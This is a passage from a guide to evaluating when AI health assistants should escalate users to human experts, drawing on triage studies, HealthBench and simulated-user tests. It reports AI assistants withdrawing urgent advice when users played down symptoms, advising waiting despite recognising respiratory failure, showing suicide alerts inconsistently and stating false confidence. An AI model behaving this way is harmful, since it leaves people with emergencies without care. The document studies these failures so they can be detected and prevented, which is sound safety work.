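| Urgent caught / non-urgent kept back | Escalations | Cost if a miss costs 20 | Cost if a miss costs 100 | Urgent cases experts see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 90% | 116 | 138 | 298 | About 6 |
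| 90% / 98% | 38 | 60 | 220 | 18 |
| 95% / 85% | 166 | 167 | 247 | About 5 |

Compared with an assistant that has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, a more cautious one with 95% and 85% prevents one miss but adds 49 unnecessary escalations. It is better only if a miss is more than 49 times as harmful as an unnecessary escalation. The healthcare workflow benchmark counted a miss as five times as bad, which would favour the less cautious assistant. With 40 slots, the more cautious assistant also gets slightly fewer urgent users to an expert.

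The results in the last column would improve if the experts took the riskiest cases first. To test this, a service can sort recorded cases by the assistant's risk estimate and count the urgent ones among the top 40.

### The ChatGPT Health study

The best-known test of an assistant's escalation decisions is *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Medicine* in February. It tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service inside ChatGPT, within days of its launch in January 2026.

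Clinicians wrote 30 cases, each with and without measurements such as blood results, for a total of 60 vignettes. The researchers ran each vignette in 16 variants, which changed the patient's race and gender and sometimes added a barrier to care or a remark, such as someone playing down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four urgency levels, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency room now), without asking questions. Three doctors had agreed on the correct level for each case.

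ChatGPT Health recommended a less urgent level than D in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%). It also recommended seeing a doctor in 65% of responses about patients who could safely have stayed at home. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes an asthma case in which ChatGPT Health identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting.

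All 64 emergency responses came from two conditions, worsening asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood). A peer reviewer of Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper questioned whether so few cases could support its main claim. The researchers then tested stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, and ChatGPT Health chose D in all 128 responses. The reviewer also pointed out that most variants barely changed the answers, so the 960 responses didn't amount to 960 separate tests.

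ChatGPT Health showed its crisis alerts inconsistently. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked 224 responses to people with suicidal thoughts for its 988 Lifeline alert. The alert appeared in only 16 of the 96 responses to people who had identified a method. All 16 came from one vignette, and the alert never appeared when the researchers added laboratory results and vital signs to that vignette.

Whether the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk", as Girish Nadkarni, a senior author, told Mount Sinai, depends on how one case is classified. The case's title describes passive suicidal thoughts (wishing to be dead without meaning to act), but the study's table lists it as active. If it counts as passive, the alert appeared in 39% of responses to passive thoughts, compared with 17% when there was a method. If it counts as active, the figure for passive thoughts is 6%. The alerts are more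 safely described as inconsistent, which is still a serious fault in a suicide alert.

### The Macquarie reply

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues at Macquarie University in Sydney tested how much of the 52% came from the format of the test (*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, 2026). They ran the 60 original vignettes through six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Instead of using the 16 variants, they changed the wording of the question and the form of the answer.

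The 52% is based on only four of the 60 vignettes, the two emergencies, each with and without measurements. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. The table shows how the six models did on those four vignettes and on all 60.

| Question and answer format | Emergencies under-triaged (four vignettes) | Answers in the accepted range (all 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, including the choice of letter | 17% | 81.8% |
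| Original wording, free text | 35% | 80.6% |
| Patient's wording, free text | 50% | 78.7% |
| Patient's wording, one letter | 21% | 84.4% |

Given the same patient message, the models under-triaged 50% of the time when they answered in free text and 21% when they had to pick a letter. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also served as judges and converted the free-text answers to letters. They scored every under-triaged free-text answer as C, which means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In the ketoacidosis case without measurements, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or they couldn't check. The judges scored only the main recommendation, so they recorded "be seen today" as a C.

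About 60% of the free-text answers made escalation depend on something the patient still had to check or report. Such an answer can be safe if the patient can do the check soon and someone reads the result. A service whose assistant gives conditional advice should therefore keep the case open, ask for the result and escalate if none arrives. A test with only one message can't show whether the service does this.

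An earlier experiment by the same group found the opposite effect of format, so neither format is always stricter. On an asthma case the group had written, three models chose emergency care in 0% to 24% of runs when they had to pick a letter, and in every run when they answered in free text.

Ramaswamy and colleagues showed that in January 2026 ChatGPT Health could describe a dangerous pattern and still recommend waiting, and that its suicide alerts were unreliable. They did not establish how often it misses real emergencies. They argued that real users' messages would probably produce even worse results, because the test vignettes were complete and well organised. The Macquarie results leave this uncertain, because patient-style wording lowered the models' scores when they answered in free text but raised them when they had to choose a lettered answer.

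Fraile Navarro and colleagues established that a headline rate from one format shouldn't guide safety decisions. They never tested ChatGPT Health, so they did not show that it is safe. They also collected new answers in each format, so some of the difference may come from the models giving different advice rather than from the scoring. One clinician rated 20 of 23 sampled answers safe, which is weak evidence either way.

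### Poor ranking or the wrong threshold?

An assistant can miss emergencies because it can't recognise them or because its threshold for recommending emergency care is wrong, and the remedies differ. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), Yamin, Kelly and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University used the same vignettes to separate the two causes. They asked each model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate conversation, for a recommendation.

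All the highlighted models, including GPT-5-mini, which ChatGPT Health reportedly used, ranked the cases well. Given a random emergency and a random non-emergency, they gave the emergency the higher probability 95% to 99% of the time. But ChatGPT Health caught only 48% of emergencies and sent about 10% of non-emergencies to the emergency room. The other models caught 94% to 100% of emergencies and raised false alarms in 12% to 28% of non-emergencies.

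Telling GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral increased the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 50%, without more false alarms. Much of the problem was therefore the threshold, which a service can change without a new model. But the threshold wasn't the whole problem, because ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would allow at the same false-alarm rate. The 95% to 99% figure also comes from the same four emergency vignettes. It fell to between 88% and 94% on a broader set that counted borderline cases as emergencies.

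Yamin and colleagues recommend reporting the whole trade-off between misses and false alarms instead of a single point. A service short of experts can then look up how many emergencies it would catch with the number of false alarms its experts have time for. In the example, which has 980 non-urgent contacts, a false alarm rate of 12% would produce about 118 unnecessary escalations and a rate of 28% about 274, both far more than the 40 slots.

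Most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated, so a service shouldn't take its threshold directly from a formula. Yamin and colleagues suggest having local clinicians review a modest sample of cases, then choosing the threshold with the lowest cost-weighted error on that sample.

### OpenAI's response and later tests

OpenAI objected to the study's design. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection" of how ChatGPT performs in the real world. The company told Medical Economics that it had built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of users had access to it.

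The Macquarie results support the point about follow-up questions, but that point doesn't explain the missing suicide alerts. A person who has named a suicide method has already given enough reason to show a phone number.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) reported that its newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, was better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. Doctors who compared answers found that it missed fewer red flags and referrals than older models or doctors writing their own answers. OpenAI also monitors live health conversations, where the share of responses with a suspected factual error fell by 71% in two months. That fall is weak evidence of better escalation, because an answer can be factually correct and still fail to send someone to hospital.

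Independent tests of later models show fewer misses, though they used different cases. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, the models answered patients' questions about breathing problems. Of 50 high-risk responses from each model, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports 23 missed emergencies, and the chatbots stated high confidence in their answers every time.

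### Emergency referrals in HealthBench

HealthBench is OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations, and emergency referral is one of its themes. The Decoder reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create it. Doctors also wrote the scoring criteria for each conversation.

*Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the 482 conversations about emergency referral, minus 29 on which the doctors had no single majority view. The remaining 453 comprised 139 emergencies, 134 non-emergencies and 180 conditional cases, where the right advice depends on missing facts. The models had to name the category of each conversation.

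The table gives results from September 2026. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three categories. The last column comes from a separate test on CARE-Bench cases, where the right action was to ask the patient for more information.

| Model | Macro-F1 | Conditional cases recognised | Non-emergencies sent to emergency care (of 134) | Needs for a question recognised (of 37) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
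| GPT Sol | 0.81 | 76% | 3 | 10 |
| Jev | 0.79 | 86% | 0 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.76 | 79% | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.72 | 70% | 0 | 3 |
| GPT Luna | 0.70 | 62% | 6 | 4 |

The models were much better at sorting whole conversations than at detecting when a patient hadn't yet given enough information. When You and colleagues asked Jev, a model built to return probabilities for fixed options, only whether it needed more information, it identified 36 of the 37 cases where it did. But it also flagged 54 of the 98 cases where it already had enough, so a service that relied on it would ask more than half of those patients needless questions.

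These scores are probably somewhat low for GPT Sol and the other general models, which ran with reasoning switched off or minimised, but dropping the conversations the doctors disagreed on made the test easier. The false alarm counts are too small to plan from. GPT Sol's 3 in 134 is compatible with a true rate of about 0.5% to 6%, which would mean about 5 to 60 unnecessary escalations among the 980 non-urgent contacts.

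Overall HealthBench scores are less useful for judging handoffs because they combine referral with other skills, such as clear communication. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports a score of 55.0 out of 100 for the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, up from 51.4 for GPT-5.5 Instant, after adjusting for answer length. Published scores can also be wrong. OpenAI corrected the HealthBench scores in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the evaluation, according to the card's change log.

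### Simulated users who play down their symptoms

Someone who doesn't want to go to hospital will often argue, and a test with one message per case can't show whether the assistant gives in. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) used conversations of up to ten exchanges, in which a language model played the users of three health services on WhatsApp: hearing support in South Africa, diabetes coaching for women in Kenya, and screening for a breathing programme in India. Local staff checked that the simulated users wrote like real ones.

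The assistants usually recognised an emergency at first, then withdrew their advice when the user played it down. A woman 32 weeks pregnant said her baby was moving less, and the Kenyan assistant escalated. She then mentioned a couple of small movements and suggested that babies sleep a lot. Neither was a good reason to relax, but the assistant replied that this "can be normal".

The Kenyan assistant held firm in only 2 of 9 scenarios of this kind at first, but in all 9 after the team changed its instructions and the software around it. The South African assistant improved less. A parent whose child had signs of meningitis asked seven times whether they could wait until morning. The revised assistant never agreed, but its most urgent advice was to go to a clinic or pharmacy "soon", so it still failed to escalate the case.

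Some failures came from the software around the model. In one Kenyan conversation, the assistant escalated a concern about high blood pressure after a birth, and the software closed the session when the user said thanks. In another, passing the case to a clinician returned the user to the main menu. Her next message, about voices telling her to harm her baby, reached neither the assistant nor a person. Changing the model's instructions couldn't fix either fault. Mittal and colleagues found them because their simulated users wrote to the services' WhatsApp numbers, as real users would. A test of the model alone would have missed them.

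The study is better at finding faults than at measuring how common they are. The team added scenarios between rounds, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, and one model both played the users and judged the conversations. In the first three Kenyan rounds, the assistant also retained information from earlier scenarios and once addressed a farmer as a new mother.

User ratings are unlikely to reveal these failures. As Mittal and colleagues point out, someone who has just played down a symptom will find a reassuring reply helpful.

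Simulated and live results can also disagree. In OpenAI's simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages complied with the company's safety policy, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced. But OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the new model with real users. The simulated users may have been unusually difficult, or the live monitoring may have missed some failures. OpenAI said it would investigate. A service that gets conflicting results like these should read a sample of its live conversations before deciding which result to believe.

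### From a flagged case to useful help

An assistant that flags 90% of urgent cases can still belong to a service that helps few people. Suppose 40% of the flagged cases reach an expert in time, and users follow the advice in 70% of those. The share of urgent users who benefit is

0.90 × 0.40 × 0.70 ≈ 0.25

In the example, the model flags 18 of the 20 urgent users. About seven reach an expert in time, and five, or 25% of the 20, act on the advice. A model that flagged all 20 would raise that share to 28%, while doubling the number who reach an expert in time would raise it to 50%. A team in this position should spend its money on the expert rota, and the unanswered questions in the ASHABot pilot also suggest this.

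A service has to calculate the percentage for each step from only the people who completed the previous step. The rate at which all users follow advice will be the wrong figure to use if people with urgent problems behave differently. It is safer to give each urgent case an ID and record when the assistant flagged it, when an expert replied, when the user read the reply and what the user then did.

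Even the 25% overstates what the service achieves. If two of the five people would have gone to hospital anyway, the handoff changed the outcome for only three. The assistant may also have harmed someone by wrongly reassuring them. Measuring the service's overall effect requires comparing its users with similar people who didn't have the assistant.

### Four stages before a full launch

A service can learn most of this in four stages, each of which exposes users to more risk than the one before.

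| Stage | What users experience | What the service learns |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases | Nothing | Whether the assistant makes the right decision on cases with known answers |
| Silent running | The usual service | How many cases the assistant would escalate, and when |
| Limited launch | The assistant, for a small group with extra expert cover | Whether experts reply in time and users follow the advice |
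| Randomised trial | The assistant or the usual service, by chance | Whether people do better with it |

Recorded cases should be real messages, with their spelling mistakes and mixed languages left in. Two experts should label each one without seeing the assistant's decision. Because urgent cases are rare, the service needs to add extra ones to the test set. If the assistant catches 18 of 20, its true rate could be from about 68% to 99%, but with 180 of 200 the range narrows to roughly 85% to 94%. The service must not use this enriched set to predict workload, because it overstates the share of escalations that are urgent. With 200 urgent and 200 other cases, urgent cases make up 90% of the 90% assistant's escalations, compared with only 16% among the 1,000 ordinary contacts.

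In silent running, the assistant receives live messages and makes decisions, but its answers go only into a log. Penda did something similar when its software ran invisibly for some clinicians. At 20 urgent contacts a week, ten weeks of silent running would add 200 real urgent cases and show whether escalations cluster on Monday mornings or after rain. But if the assistant detects an emergency, such as a child who has drunk pesticide, a person must see the alert at once, and the service should count that case separately.

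The limited launch could cover one district during the hours when an expert is on duty. At first, experts should check all the assistant's answers the same day, and then a falling share as results come in. This takes a lot of their time, so the group of users has to be small. The service should also test the fallbacks, for example by having the officer on duty ignore a test case and checking that it moves to the next person.

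The trial's main outcome should be whether urgent users got suitable help in time, since an assistant can increase escalations without helping anyone. Suppose 15% of urgent users get such help and act on it under the usual service, and the assistant would raise this to 25%. The trial would need about 250 urgent users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 20 urgent users per 1,000 contacts, that means about 25,000 contacts in all.

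Both groups also compete for the same experts. If the assistant fills the officer's queue, people in the comparison group wait longer, and the assistant looks better than it is. Giving each group its own officers would prevent this, but both groups need equal officer hours so that the effect of extra staff isn't mistaken for a benefit of the AI. Randomly assigning whole districts is often the practical way to do this, though it requires more users. Reviewers who don't know which group a case came from should decide whether it was urgent. If the assistant's flags defined urgency, the results would omit the urgent cases it missed.

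### Auditing the cases nobody escalated

Once the service is live, experts should keep checking a random sample of the cases the assistant didn't escalate, but a small sample is likely to miss rare urgent cases. In the example with about 38 escalations, the assistant keeps 962 cases, two of them urgent. An auditor who reads 100 of these at random has about an 80% chance of missing both, so finding no urgent cases is very weak evidence that the service is safe.

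Sampling riskier cases more heavily and correcting for this afterwards works better. Over ten weeks, the assistant keeps about 9,620 cases. The service could audit half of the 1,000 rated riskiest and one in 20 of the others, or about 93 cases a week. At two minutes each, that takes about three hours a week. To correct for the uneven sampling, each missed case found in the risky group counts as two, and each one found among the others counts as 20.

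Suppose the auditors find five misses in the risky group and one among the others. The estimated number of missed cases is 5 × 2 + 1 × 20 = 30. With 180 urgent cases correctly escalated, the assistant has caught an estimated 180 of 210, or about 86%. If the auditors had not happened to pick the one low-risk miss, the estimated share caught would have been 95%. A service should therefore publish the range along with the estimate and avoid drawing strong conclusions from one audit.

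Auditors should not see the assistant's risk estimate. They should read cases within a day, because a missed emergency may still be treatable. If they find one, the service contacts the user before filling in the form. Complaints, repeat contacts and clinic records can point to other misses, but they can't replace the audit because they aren't random samples.

### Checking each language separately

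A good average can hide a bad result for a small group. Suppose 180 urgent users write in the main language and 20 in a minority language. If the assistant catches 169 of the first group and 11 of the second, its overall rate is 90%, but its rate for the minority language is only 55%.

Performance does differ this much between languages in practice. In the Indian service that Mittal and colleagues tested, the medical model MedGemma routed every English conversation correctly. In Hindi and in mixed Hindi and English, it consistently missed short phrases that decided whether the user was eligible, such as "only for a week".

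Live data would take a long time to reveal a gap like this. If one contact in ten is in the minority language, the service sees about two urgent cases a week in that language. The service can test faster by having native speakers rewrite the same 200 urgent cases in every language and script that users write in. Because the cases are the same, any difference in the results comes from the language. Spoken cases should go through the speech recognition system too.

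The service should also compare waiting times and completed referrals by language and, where users agree to share these details, by age, gender, disability and district.

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that groups get equal treatment. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race on missed urgent cases, which made up 17.0% of responses for Black patients and 14.3% for white patients. But their results were consistent with Black patients having anywhere from half to more than seven times the odds of a miss that white patients had.

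### When to stop

Before launch, when nobody has yet invested months in the assistant's success, the service should write down its conditions for stopping. It also needs to name a person who can switch off the assistant without asking permission.

A rule to stop after any missed urgent case would close the example service in its first week, because an assistant that catches 90% of urgent cases misses two of 20. A weekly set of 20 invented urgent messages, sent through the live system, is a steadier test because the service knows the right answer to each. If the rule is to pause after five or more misses in a set, an assistant that still catches 90% would trigger it by chance about twice a year, while one that had dropped to 70% would trigger it in about three weeks out of four. The software should remove the invented messages before they take up an expert's time, except in an announced drill.

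Other events justify a pause straight away:

- a plain red flag, such as a poisoning, gets no referral
- no expert is on duty, or red-flag cases wait longer than the agreed limit
- the software loses escalated cases or closes open ones
- an audit shows that one language group gets far fewer necessary escalations than the others

A change of model should also trigger a pause until the new version passes the recorded cases and the simulated conversations. Suppliers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so the weekly test messages matter even when nothing seems to have changed.

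While the assistant is paused, the service should keep showing its fixed red-flag messages and emergency numbers, tell users that the assistant is unavailable, and give them another way to reach a person. Staff should then work through every open case, starting with those closest to their deadlines.
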